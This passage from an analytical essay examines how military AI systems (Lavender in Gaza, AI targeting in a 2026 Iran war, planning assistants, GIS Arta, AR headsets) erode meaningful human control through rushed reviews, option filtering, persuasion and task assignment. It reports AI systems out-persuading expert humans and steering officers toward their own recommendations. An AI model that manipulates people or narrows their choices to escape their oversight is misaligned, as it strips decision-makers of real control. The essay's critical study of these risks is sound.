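If this account is accurate, it is the closest known case to what Sparrow and Henschke predicted, because a recommendation gained the force of an order while people kept the formal power to refuse it. Officers' superiors granted the system this authority after one test, rather than individual officers gradually coming to trust it. B. said people stopped making fuller checks once the system seemed to be right most of the time.

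The 10 percent error rate probably understates the problem. It came from a sample taken at one time, but B. said the military lowered the score needed for a strike on days when it ran short of targets. "They really shouted at us," he said of the demand for more. A lower threshold adds people rated less likely to be operatives, so it tends to raise the number of targets and the error rate. B. said the system then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives.

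Checking whether a target was male could not catch most of these mistakes. A civilian man whom Lavender marked because he used a phone that had belonged to a militant would pass the check. Applying the sample's 10 percent error rate to all 37,000 people marked would give 3,700 errors, but this is not an estimate of how many people the military killed by mistake. The list kept changing, the rate may not apply to all of it, and the reports do not establish how many of the marked people the military attacked.

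Some officers defended the practice. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time, and that in war one has to accept the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a reason to use the system, but not a reason to limit the check to 20 seconds. The military could have used Lavender to rank suspects and then investigated only as many as its staff could handle.

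A second tool made the time shortage seem less avoidable than it was. According to the same report, a system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and they then had to strike before he left. Officers could have confirmed his identity days earlier, since they didn't need to know his location to do so.

The Israeli military rejects the central claims. It told +972 Magazine that it does not use AI to incriminate people and that its tools only assist officers, and it denied having a kill list. It said an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate under its directives and international law. In a statement quoted in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* (2024), it called some claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its rules. It has said that Gospel helped it identify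 enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). In November 2023, the military had acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with the journalist behind both investigations, reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

The two accounts contradict each other on whether officers had to examine the evidence against each person. On other points both could be true, because a written rule can require an analyst to verify every target without specifying how long the analyst should take. The testimony of six people with first-hand experience is substantial evidence, but outsiders cannot question them or see how typical their units were. Records of how long each review took and how many targets reviewers rejected would settle much of the dispute,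 but the military's denial includes neither.

### The pace of the war with Iran

The United States has confirmed that it used AI in its 2026 war with Iran, but has not said how carefully people checked the results. In a video quoted in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), Admiral Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, said advanced AI tools helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, declined to name the tools. People familiar with the operations told Manson anonymously that they were Maven and Claude (*US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, 2026).

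American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 2,000 in the first four days. Jessica Dorsey, who studies military AI and the law of war at Utrecht University, said in Banker's *AI "държи изпити" на бойното поле в Иран* (2026) that the coalition against Islamic State took about six months to hit 2,000 targets in Iraq and Syria. After three weeks, the pace in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS figure cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

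These numbers, which cover only the targets that forces struck and omit the number of reviewers and their hours, are not enough to work out how long reviews lasted. The first day's figure is especially hard to interpret because planners can prepare targets months before a war. The later pace is more informative, since by then staff were probably finding and checking many targets during the fighting.

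Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, which relays American newspaper investigations, says that with AI about 20 people could do in hours what once took 2,000 analysts weeks. If 20 people had also reviewed 400 targets a day in 12-hour shifts, each target could have had 36 minutes of one person's time. There is no evidence that the military organised the work this way. The calculation shows only that a very fast campaign does not prove that reviews lasted seconds.

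The strike on the school in Minab shows why reviewers need time to check targets, although nobody has established that AI played a part. The strike apparently relied on outdated intelligence. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that the school had a website and active social media, and that satellite images showed a wall between it and the neighboring naval base. A reviewer with half an hour and permission to look beyond the official database might have noticed that it was a school. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether a human had verified the target, and in late March they were still waiting for an official explanation.

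GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) warns that people now tend to blame AI when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it. Congress has found it hard to get such evidence. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that these leaders did not know how the military was using AI against Iran, though one Republican member of the Armed Services Committee said he was confident that a human was in the loop. In June, Representative Ansari of Arizona proposed that the Pentagon report on its use of AI in planning, carrying out and evaluating the strikes (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

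At a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two research institutes and a university (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*). None represented the Pentagon, so their testimony is informed opinion about the danger rather than new evidence of how long American officers spend on a target. A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, which may have led to faulty operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators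 Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, later told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, the pressure on reviewers may not even produce a military advantage, since the war was still going on nearly nine months after it began.

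### How overloaded staff may cope

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College, expect that keeping a human in the loop will fail in fast, intense wars because of how overloaded people behave. They compare reviewers to two characters in the television comedy *I Love Lucy* who have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, the women hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths and clothes. Their supervisor sees that none have slipped through and orders the belt to run faster.

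If a commander's staff clear 400 targets by evening only because they skipped checks, she may see the total and wrongly conclude that they can handle 500 the next day.

Hill and Gerras expect staff to cope in three main ways. The first is bundling, in which one approval covers many smaller recommendations. For example, an officer deciding on 60 vehicles might approve "the northern convoy" as a single target. If two of the vehicles are ambulances, she may never learn they were on the list. She is formally in the loop for all 60, but Hill and Gerras say that in practice she is closer to a supervisor on the loop.

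Staff may also accept each recommendation without the check that procedure requires, or change the system's settings without permission. An officer could lower the priority of some decisions, ask for shorter summaries, or let the system handle more cases automatically. Each change shortens her queue, but it can disrupt other units that rely on the old settings. A shorter summary might also leave out a detail that would have made her reject a target.

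This prediction draws on psychology and a few reported cases, and Hill and Gerras did not test it. Their main example of deference is B.'s 20-second check. But on B.'s account, superiors in Gaza had approved the shortcut and lowered the threshold themselves. The example therefore supports the claim that large volumes of targets lead to shallow review, but it is weaker evidence that staff will break the rules on their own initiative.

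Hill and Gerras conclude that lethal AI systems that act without human intervention are probably inevitable, because human delays would ruin the coordination of a fast-moving force. This assumes that decision-makers cannot take more time. That is true when a missile is approaching a ship, but a headquarters that has created the rush by demanding more targets can demand fewer, which makes the case for removing the human much weaker. An enemy who also uses AI would make this difference less clear, because a commander who slows down may lose targets that move or give the enemy time to strike first.

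### When faster analysis leaves more time for judgment

Hawkins gave the opposite account of AI's effect on review, telling Manson that it handles the first screening of incoming data and lets human analysts concentrate on "higher-level analysis and verification". This is possible in principle, and the formula for review time shows when it would happen.

Suppose the ten reviewers, who have 120 hours a day for 40 targets, spend two and a half hours per target finding and arranging the evidence and half an hour judging it. If an AI system takes over the first part, they can spend up to three hours judging each target, six times as long as before. This gain shrinks as the number of targets rises, and at 240 a day the team is back to half an hour each. At 400 a day, reviewers have only 18 minutes per target to judge evidence that they did not collect themselves and may understand less well.

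Faster analysis gives people more time for judgment only if the additional targets it produces don't use up the time it saves. That is most likely when a commander limits the number of targets to what the staff can review, or when the situation limits it, as in a search for one particular missile launcher. Staff must also spend the saved time on checking. They need access to the original evidence, and their superiors must not count a rejected target as lost output.

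A team can also divide its time unevenly. With 400 targets, the ten reviewers could spend five minutes on each of 360 routine ones and still have two and a quarter hours for each of the other 40. This works if they can tell which targets are doubtful. If they use the AI system's own confidence scores to choose the 40, they will miss the errors to which it gave high confidence scores.

Public statements suggest that armed forces value speed and volume at least as much as longer deliberation. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in Britain and Europe, told Banker that newer AI models let the military make far more decisions, much faster. *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named "targeting cycles" among the areas where AI gives an advantage. The two statements describe no limit on output, though they don't show that commanders gave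 reviewers less time.

There is also little public evidence that the time saved has protected civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after its introduction, although other changes in the campaign could explain this.

*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) recommends mandatory human verification of lethal actions and reviews of where AI's choices failed. Mandatory verification would not prevent rushed reviews by itself, because a commander could comply with 20-second checks unless the rule also set a minimum review time or a maximum number of targets.

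Even a reviewer with three hours for each target can examine only the information she receives. If AI does the first screening, as Hawkins described, it may already have discarded the intercept that would have ruled out a building as a target before she opens the file.

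## How systems steer people by filtering options and assigning tasks

Software that screens evidence can also screen choices. If a planning system drops a plan before the commander sees the list, she cannot pick it, even if she has plenty of time and distrusts machines. Software can also direct the people who carry out the work by giving each of them one small task after another, as handheld devices do in some warehouses. It does not need formal authority to filter options or assign tasks.

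### A free choice among three plans

Suppose an enemy garrison holds a town with an important bridge, and a brigade commander asks a planning system for ways to take it. The system drafts four plans and scores each from 0 to 10 on speed, the safety of her own troops and the safety of the town's residents. It then combines the scores:

Total = 0.5 × speed + 0.3 × own troops + 0.2 × residents

| Plan | Speed | Own troops | Residents | Total | Total with equal weights |
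|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombard the town, then enter | 9 | 7 | 1 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Attack from the north | 8 | 4 | 5 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Attack across the river | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Surround the town and leave the garrison a road out | 2 | 8 | 9 | 5.2 | 6.3 |

The system displays only the three options it ranks highest. The commander discusses them for an hour with her staff and a military lawyer. She rejects the top-ranked option, a bombardment, because it would kill too many residents, and chooses an attack from the north.

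She had enough time, understood the plans she saw, and overruled the machine's top recommendation. But she never considered surrounding the town, which was the safest of the four plans for both her soldiers and the residents. With equal weights, it would have been first on her list.

The weights may be reasonable. If enemy reinforcements will arrive tomorrow, speed deserves to count for half. But somebody else chose the weights, perhaps months earlier and for a different kind of operation, and nothing on her screen shows that they determined which plans she would see. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue more generally that important political and ethical choices can become part of a system's architecture, where commanders do not notice them.

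An inspector looking for rubber-stamping might count how often officers reject the system's first recommendation. This commander would pass, because the count covers only plans that reach the screen. The inspector would need to see the discarded plans and the weights to notice the filter.

Human staffs also filter options, and commanders want them to. E-International Relations (2022) describes how U.S. Army and Marine Corps staffs identify in advance when a commander will have to decide, and list possible responses in a spreadsheet called a decision support matrix. In battle, the commander may therefore choose from a list that others wrote days earlier. The article concludes that a decision is the output of a process, so people can give up much of their control before the moment of choice.

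Software could make filtering easier to inspect. A planning officer may forget which ideas he dropped or be embarrassed to mention them, but a system can store every discarded plan with its score. The commander would still need access to that list and a reason to open it. With a human staff, she may hear about a discarded plan without asking, because the captain who proposed it is in the room and thinks she should have seen it.

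### Ranking, defaults and drafted orders

Ranking an item low can have the same effect as removing it. If a system lists 200 possible threats and an analyst has time to examine 20, she will probably never look at the one ranked 150th. A default has a weaker effect because she can still choose something else if she makes the effort.

A system that drafts orders can steer a commander by making some plans quicker to put into action than others. An order to attack from the north needs an artillery timetable, a supply plan and boundaries between battalions. If the system has already written all this for the plan it recommends, and the staff would need four hours to write it for another, the commander may sensibly choose the system's plan even if it is worse, because it is ready. This pressure would disappear if the system could draft all the orders equally fast and did so before she chose.

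A system can steer its users without recommending anything. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes between tools that describe a situation, tools that predict what will happen and tools that advise what to do. Even a descriptive tool selects what to put on the map, and its data lack much of the context that explains why people behave as they do. Bode warns that focusing on the person who approves the final step diverts attention from earlier stages, such as preparing the data. That person can then become "ornamental", a reassuring presence with no real effect on the decision.

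Russia's reported Svod system is mainly a descriptive tool. According to Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?*, it appears designed to combine data from drones, other sensors and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. Analysts think Russia is introducing such technology partly because its officers make decisions slowly. A shared picture could help those officers, but whatever it omits is missing for every unit that uses it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat describe a similar problem, "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who rely on the same models lose the variety of viewpoints that might reveal a surprise or a deception. For example, if three brigades separately propose the same attack, their division commander may take the agreement as confirmation, even though all three got the idea from the same software.

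The wording of a request also filters options. An officer who asks for ways to strike a target will get a list that may not include waiting. Project Ploughshares cites the researchers Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey on a human tendency to act even when doing nothing would have a better result. A list of only actions would reinforce that tendency.

In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part article for the U.S. National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that ranking, framing and narrowing options limit independent judgment before a person engages with the decision. The second part divides systems into five levels of autonomy. Filtering becomes a risk at the second level, where the software only advises and a person still has primary authority. People can therefore lose control over their options before the software carries out any tasks itself, which it first does at the third level.

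They also write that early intelligence and surveillance systems have already shown this narrowing, but they cite no study. Their account of how it could happen is plausible, but it does not establish how often it happens or how many good options people miss.

They also warn that the same data systems may both inform a decision and report its results. Suppose the planning system measures the attack on the town by how quickly the brigade took the bridge. It will record a quick capture as a success, and the system's developers will have no reason to change its weights. Information about deaths among residents, which might have persuaded them to do so, would have to come from outside the system.

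### What happened in the wargames

The most dramatic account of this kind of steering is a fictional story in *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026), about the officer who finds unrequested strike orders on her screen. She tries to reach a ground unit that could confirm the threat, but jamming blocks the call. A 60-second countdown starts beside the button that authorises the strike, and the story ends before she decides. The story shows how a draft, a default and a deadline could together steer an officer, but it isn't evidence that this has happened to anyone.

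The same article reports two real exercises from July 2025, both using Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network. In a wargame at the U.S. Army War College, the organisers discouraged one team from using AI at the start because of problems in earlier experiments. Once the rules permitted it, the team immediately asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, yet one of them still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because it was slow to change course.

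This is good evidence that a machine's first suggestion can hinder a team, and that one person may defend it even after others have found the flaw. It does not show that the machine was worse than a human adviser, because teams also stick to bad plans from colleagues, and the article reports no comparison with a team whose first plan came from a person.

In the other exercise, students training as Army strategists had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, and the human facilitator pointed out the omission. Donovan had failed to add an option, which would be just as hard for the students to notice as if it had discarded one. Still, the students did not simply follow Donovan, as their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation.

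Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the model's omission of Taiwan to a basic limit of generative AI, which they think cannot reason about things without precedent. That explanation seems too strong for this case. Taiwan is one of the most familiar subjects in discussions of China and the United States, so it probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Asking the model to list neglected regional issues might have been enough to make it mention Taiwan.

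They call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential", and the model they tested is old by late-2026 standards. A newer model would be more likely to notice the limits on resources, but it could still anchor a team to its first plan, perhaps more firmly, because a better first plan gives people less reason to look for another.

Other exercises suggest benefits. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that AI helped novice planners complete more work and apply doctrine more deeply in a November 2025 wargame at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College. A novice with no plan of her own may see more options with the system than without it, but an experienced planner has more to lose if she reads the machine's answer before developing her own. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore recommend thinking about a problem before consulting the AI.

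That advice would be harder to follow if one system supported every stage of planning. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, a 2026 paper on automating military planning, notes that little research has explored such a system and proposes to fill the gap. A staff using separate tools might recover an idea at one stage that it lost at another. If a single system carried its shortlist from the first analysis to the final order, a discarded plan would be less likely to return.

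### When the system argues for an option

A system can also try to talk people into one of the options it displays. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June 2026, compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In most of these, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral subject.

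| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two studies) | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching included practice against the AI that had beaten them.

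The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from how much information they delivered. They wrote an average of 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

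The last experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Planners who read long explanations at a desk are probably the officers most exposed to this kind of persuasion. If a system gives 37 reasons for attacking from the north, a tired major may find the case convincing without being able to check ten of them. A developer who judged a planning assistant by how often officers accepted its plans would also favour persuasive explanations, whether or not the plans were good.

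The results are much weaker evidence about a sergeant in combat. She can't read 294 words while being shot at, and the AI lost its advantage when messages were short and slow. The largest sum at stake was £1, and agreeing with a policy or giving away a few pence is very different from agreeing to cross a street under fire. The researchers had also instructed the systems to persuade, which an armed force need not do. Participants were strangers to their partners, while soldiers work with officers and comrades they know.

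The effect also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's influence on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with no lasting effect on donations. This fading matters for elections, but it offers little reassurance in a headquarters, where the commander only has to stay persuaded until the order is signed.

### Instruction, measurement and sanction at work

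Software that assigns tasks can steer people without persuading them. Researchers use the term "algorithmic management" for the use of software to allocate, monitor and evaluate work. Warehouses and trucking are two of its best-known settings.

A warehouse scanner might direct a worker to fetch two boxes of batteries from aisle 14. She walks there and scans the boxes, and the scanner shows her the next task. The software also records that she took 48 seconds, when the target was 40. If she is often slow, a warning appears in her file, and after several warnings she may lose her job. This cycle of instruction, action, measurement and possible sanction repeats hundreds of times in a shift.

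She doesn't have to believe that aisle 14 is the best place to go next, and she can't judge whether it is, because she can't see the customer's full order or where her colleagues are. A manager chose the target time and decided what happens to people who miss it, but he may never speak to her. In practice, the software controls the sequence of her tasks, while the managers who set the rules still control the purpose of her work.

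The measurement also affects how she works. If the software records speed but not damage, she has a reason to throw the boxes. Her supervisor will then see a fast worker, and the company will record the cost of the broken batteries elsewhere in its accounts.

A truck driver has more freedom between instructions. Software may assign her a load, a route and a delivery time, while sensors in the cab record speed and hard braking. She still decides how to deal with ice, traffic and her own tiredness, and she may drive hundreds of kilometres before anyone can inspect her work. The company can use her record to decide on bonuses or future loads, so she may be penalised weeks after the driving in question.

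Measurement can also protect workers. U.S. rules require most long-haul drivers to use an electronic logging device, which records driving time so that inspectors can enforce legal limits. If a dispatcher wants two more hours from a driver, she can point to the log instead of having only her own claim that she is too tired.

### Artillery software in Ukraine

New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) draws the most explicit comparison with civilian work, describing Ukraine's GIS Arta program. Artillery units mark themselves as open for "jobs", much as drivers make themselves available for passengers. An algorithm compares the type and position of each target with the range and ammunition of the available guns, and assigns fire missions. It can assign a mission in as little as 30 to 45 seconds after a target is found. The program can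 also direct guns in several places at the same target, and because no battery has to do all the firing, each can move before the enemy fires back.

Whether this is advice or instruction depends on a person's role in the process. According to New America, a user selects a target on a touchscreen, and the program highlights the batteries within range. That user receives advice, having chosen what to attack and being able to see which guns could do it. But a gun crew receives a mission with a target that it did not choose and probably cannot see.

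Gun crews were firing at coordinates from observers and fire-control staff more than a century before GIS Arta. The software's main contribution is to match targets with guns, a choice officers used to make with maps and radios. The program supports an officer's decision if she still approves each match, but if missions reach the crew directly and the crew normally fires, it has de facto control over which guns fire, although people still choose the targets.

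The published descriptions do not make clear whether the program normally sends crews assignments or requests. New America writes that it assigns missions, while *UKRAINE CONFLICT*, an article from June 2022, describes it as distributing "requests for fire support" to the nearest available platforms. A crew can decline a request if it is short of shells or about to move, but it may have to carry out an assignment.

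Neither account mentions the second half of the warehouse cycle, in which the software scores workers and the scores have consequences. A driver who often refuses jobs may lose income, but there is no sign that GIS Arta penalizes a battery for turning down a mission. Officers presumably notice which batteries fire, as they did before the software existed.

These accounts are also several years old, and Ukrainian forces have changed much of their technology since, so the accounts are weak evidence of how crews use GIS Arta in 2026. The Ukrainian Ground Forces' page on missile forces and artillery describes another program, a software suite called Kropyva, as helping artillery units. This suggests a tool rather than a superior, but official wording is weak evidence of how gun crews use the software.

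An American exercise came closer to giving software the role of a superior. Small Wars Journal reports that in a two-week simulation at the Command and General Staff College, a large language model acted as the higher headquarters for 61 students who played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division. A real higher headquarters gives a division its missions, so the students practised working under software. The simulation was meant to let staffs train without tying up the headquarters above them, and the college faculty remained in charge of the course. It shows that an army can use a language model as a higher headquarters in an exercise, but it is not evidence that any army intends to do so in war.

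### Headsets with AI assistants

A headset could steer individual soldiers in both ways, by filtering what they see and showing them what to do next. The U.S. Army's first attempt, Microsoft's Integrated Visual Augmentation System, failed, and soldiers complained that it was heavy and made them nauseous. In April 2025 the Army transferred the contract to the defence company Anduril and started a successor programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command. The Army does not intend to test, produce or field any further version of the old headset, according to *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E.

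The successor was still a prototype in late 2026. DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026) reports that Army Rangers tested Anduril's first version that summer. The company plans to deliver 170 prototypes of a new design, with tests starting in early 2027, and one of its executives said a production contract could follow in fiscal 2028. Rivet, a competitor that makes smart glasses, has delivered 70 prototypes, its chief executive said in an interview for *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (Terrill, 2026). No army unit is yet known to use either product in combat.

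Rivet and Anduril both describe a soldier who gives the orders. Rivet's chief executive imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent, which commands robots and drones. Anduril's headset would use language models to turn ordinary speech, such as a call to evacuate a wounded comrade, into digital commands for machines, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. As they describe it, the team is a centaur, with the human directing the machines. Some of this goes beyond what the Army asked for. Anduril is paying for the voice control itself, and its executive said that wearable AI models could do more than the programme originally planned.

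But the same display would also show the soldier a map, routes and nearby drones, and mark threats such as enemy trucks and artillery. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, has promised soldiers "an AI partner embedded in your display", as quoted in Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025). Labels and routes are advice, but when a soldier sees one route and one marked threat, the system has also filtered what they see.

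Critics, by contrast, expect information overload. Former soldiers and analysts at the research organisation RAND told reporters that someone who has to follow radio messages, graphics and her real surroundings at once could lose concentration. Developers would naturally respond by showing less. If the software chooses what to remove, the soldier may not know that it has hidden a second route or a less likely threat.

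Anduril's controller would help her return quickly to her own view of the street. It shows brief information when she holds a button for a moment and more detail when she holds it longer, and the display clears when she lets go. This helps against misleading labels, but it cannot reveal anything the system left out.

Reversing the direction of command, so that the system instructs the soldier, would require little new hardware. A headset that sends a soldier's instructions to a drone could also display a task for the soldier, and its cameras and position data could record whether she carried it out. The Army would then have the instruction and measurement parts of the warehouse cycle, and it could use military discipline as the sanction. There is no public evidence that the Army plans to use the headsets this way.

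### What workplaces can prove about armies

Warehouses show that people will carry out long sequences of instructions from software without regarding it as a boss, understanding the plan or agreeing with each step. This supports the minotaur argument, which assumes only that a human superior requires people to follow the software's instructions.

Evidence from workplaces cannot show that soldiers would comply in the same way. Warehouse workers who hate the scanner can quit, so those who remain tend to tolerate it or badly need the wages. Studying only them would overstate how readily people accept such work. Soldiers who object usually have to stay. Their resistance is more likely to take the form of delays, false reports or repeated headset failures, and software that relied on those reports would record that they had obeyed.

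Military tasks are also harder to check than warehouse tasks. A scan quickly confirms that a warehouse worker has taken the right box. If a display tells a soldier to watch a window for an hour and nobody appears, the software cannot easily determine whether the task was pointless, whether her presence deterred the enemy or whether she fell asleep. The enemy also tries to corrupt the data, a problem that warehouse stock does not pose. Poor measurement makes it harder to control soldiers through scores, but it also lets a system that assigns bad tasks continue for longer before anyone notices.

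Officers are an important safeguard in armies because they can overrule software and have the rank to make soldiers follow them instead. But having someone with that authority is not enough, since warehouse supervisors have similar powers. A supervisor who lets workers ignore the scanner will see her shift's average speed fall, and her manager may hold it against her. A lieutenant has better reasons to intervene. She may be behind the same wall as her soldiers, she can see that the route on their displays is blocked, and she is responsible for their lives.

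She will find it harder to do so if her battalion ranks platoons by the share of assigned tasks they complete on time. Every task she cancels would then lower her platoon's score, including the ones she was right to cancel.

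## What meaningful human control requires when the human is being directed

A lieutenant who can cancel any task on her soldiers' displays has formal control, even if her battalion gives her a lower rating for doing so. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have debated for more than a decade what else people need for their control to be meaningful. Most of them were considering weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Software that tells people where to shoot but leaves the shooting to them raises many of the same questions and a few new ones.

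### From human control to meaningful human control

In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British weapons-law organisation Article 36, welcomed the promise and took it to rule out fully autonomous weapons, but argued that the government still had to explain what human control meant. Somebody always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, and the organisation did not regard that alone as enough. The Ministry of Defence had already cast doubt on the promise in 2011, when it wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them unaided, and that such attacks could be legal.

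The organisation therefore asked for meaningful control over each attack and named three requirements. The operator and the planners need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the effects of the weapon, and why an object "has been suggested as a target". A human has to start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the result.

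The requirement to know why the object was suggested already fits decision support. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) came closer to the case of the directed operator when it wrote that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a paper for diplomats at United Nations talks in Geneva, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without clear awareness of the situation, is not exercising human control in a substantive sense. According to Article 36's summary, the paper calls for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user, timely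 human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability "to a certain standard". It also asks for control before, during and after an attack, and at levels of command above the people doing the fighting. These elements are sensible but general, and they don't specify how much a soldier has to know or whether it is enough for somebody else to know it.

### One strike that a human approved

Suppose the sergeant from the earlier example is holding the mill with her squad. She must still carry out the tasks on her display unless the lieutenant grants an exception. The display now outlines a farmhouse labeled "enemy observer, 91 percent" and shows an order for her squad to hit the upper floor with a rocket within 90 seconds. The launcher unlocks only when she presses "confirm".

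The system inferred that an observer was in the house because a radio there had transmitted three times that day, each time while shells were landing on the battalion. But the radio belongs to volunteers who run an ambulance service from the house and call out their crews whenever shelling starts. A corporal in the squad saw someone carry stretchers inside that morning. He does not mention it, because neither he nor the sergeant knows that the system relied on the radio, and she presses "confirm".

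The strike passes any test that requires only human approval. It also meets Article 36's requirement for a positive human action. It fails the requirement for information because the sergeant knows what the system concluded but not why. The strike has further faults under more exact accounts of meaningful human control, which differ on how much her ignorance matters.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that he ought to help someone in the street but be unable to go out, because his decision process does not respond to that reason. Someone acting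 under brainwashing fails the second condition, because the process is not his own.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat people, software and interfaces together as one decision process, and turn the two conditions into requirements for its design. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracking concerns what the system would do if things were different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

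The farmhouse strike has the same fault. The battalion commander wants to spare medics and stop people who direct enemy artillery. A system that tracked those reasons would treat an observer and an ambulance volunteer differently, but this one responded to a radio transmitting during shelling, which either of them might have. The fault would remain even if an observer had been in the house, because the system would have been right only by luck.

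But one mistake does not prove that a system fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. An army would need to know how often the system confuses radios of this kind, and whether anyone tested it where civilians use them.

The system can track the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the operator's, as long as those reasons are human and relevant. This is often an advantage. If the sergeant wanted to shoot a prisoner in revenge, a system that refused to help her would be tracking legislators' reasons instead of hers. But it also means that a minotaur team could satisfy the tracking condition even if its soldiers did not understand the tasks they carried out, provided the software responded perfectly to the commander's and legislators' reasons.

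The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car at the moment of the crash, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. With complex machines, the responsible person can be someone other than the operator. A pilot should check beforehand whether an automatic collision-avoidance system will let him do what he ought to do, but he relies on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If they failed to do their part, responsibility may trace back to them.

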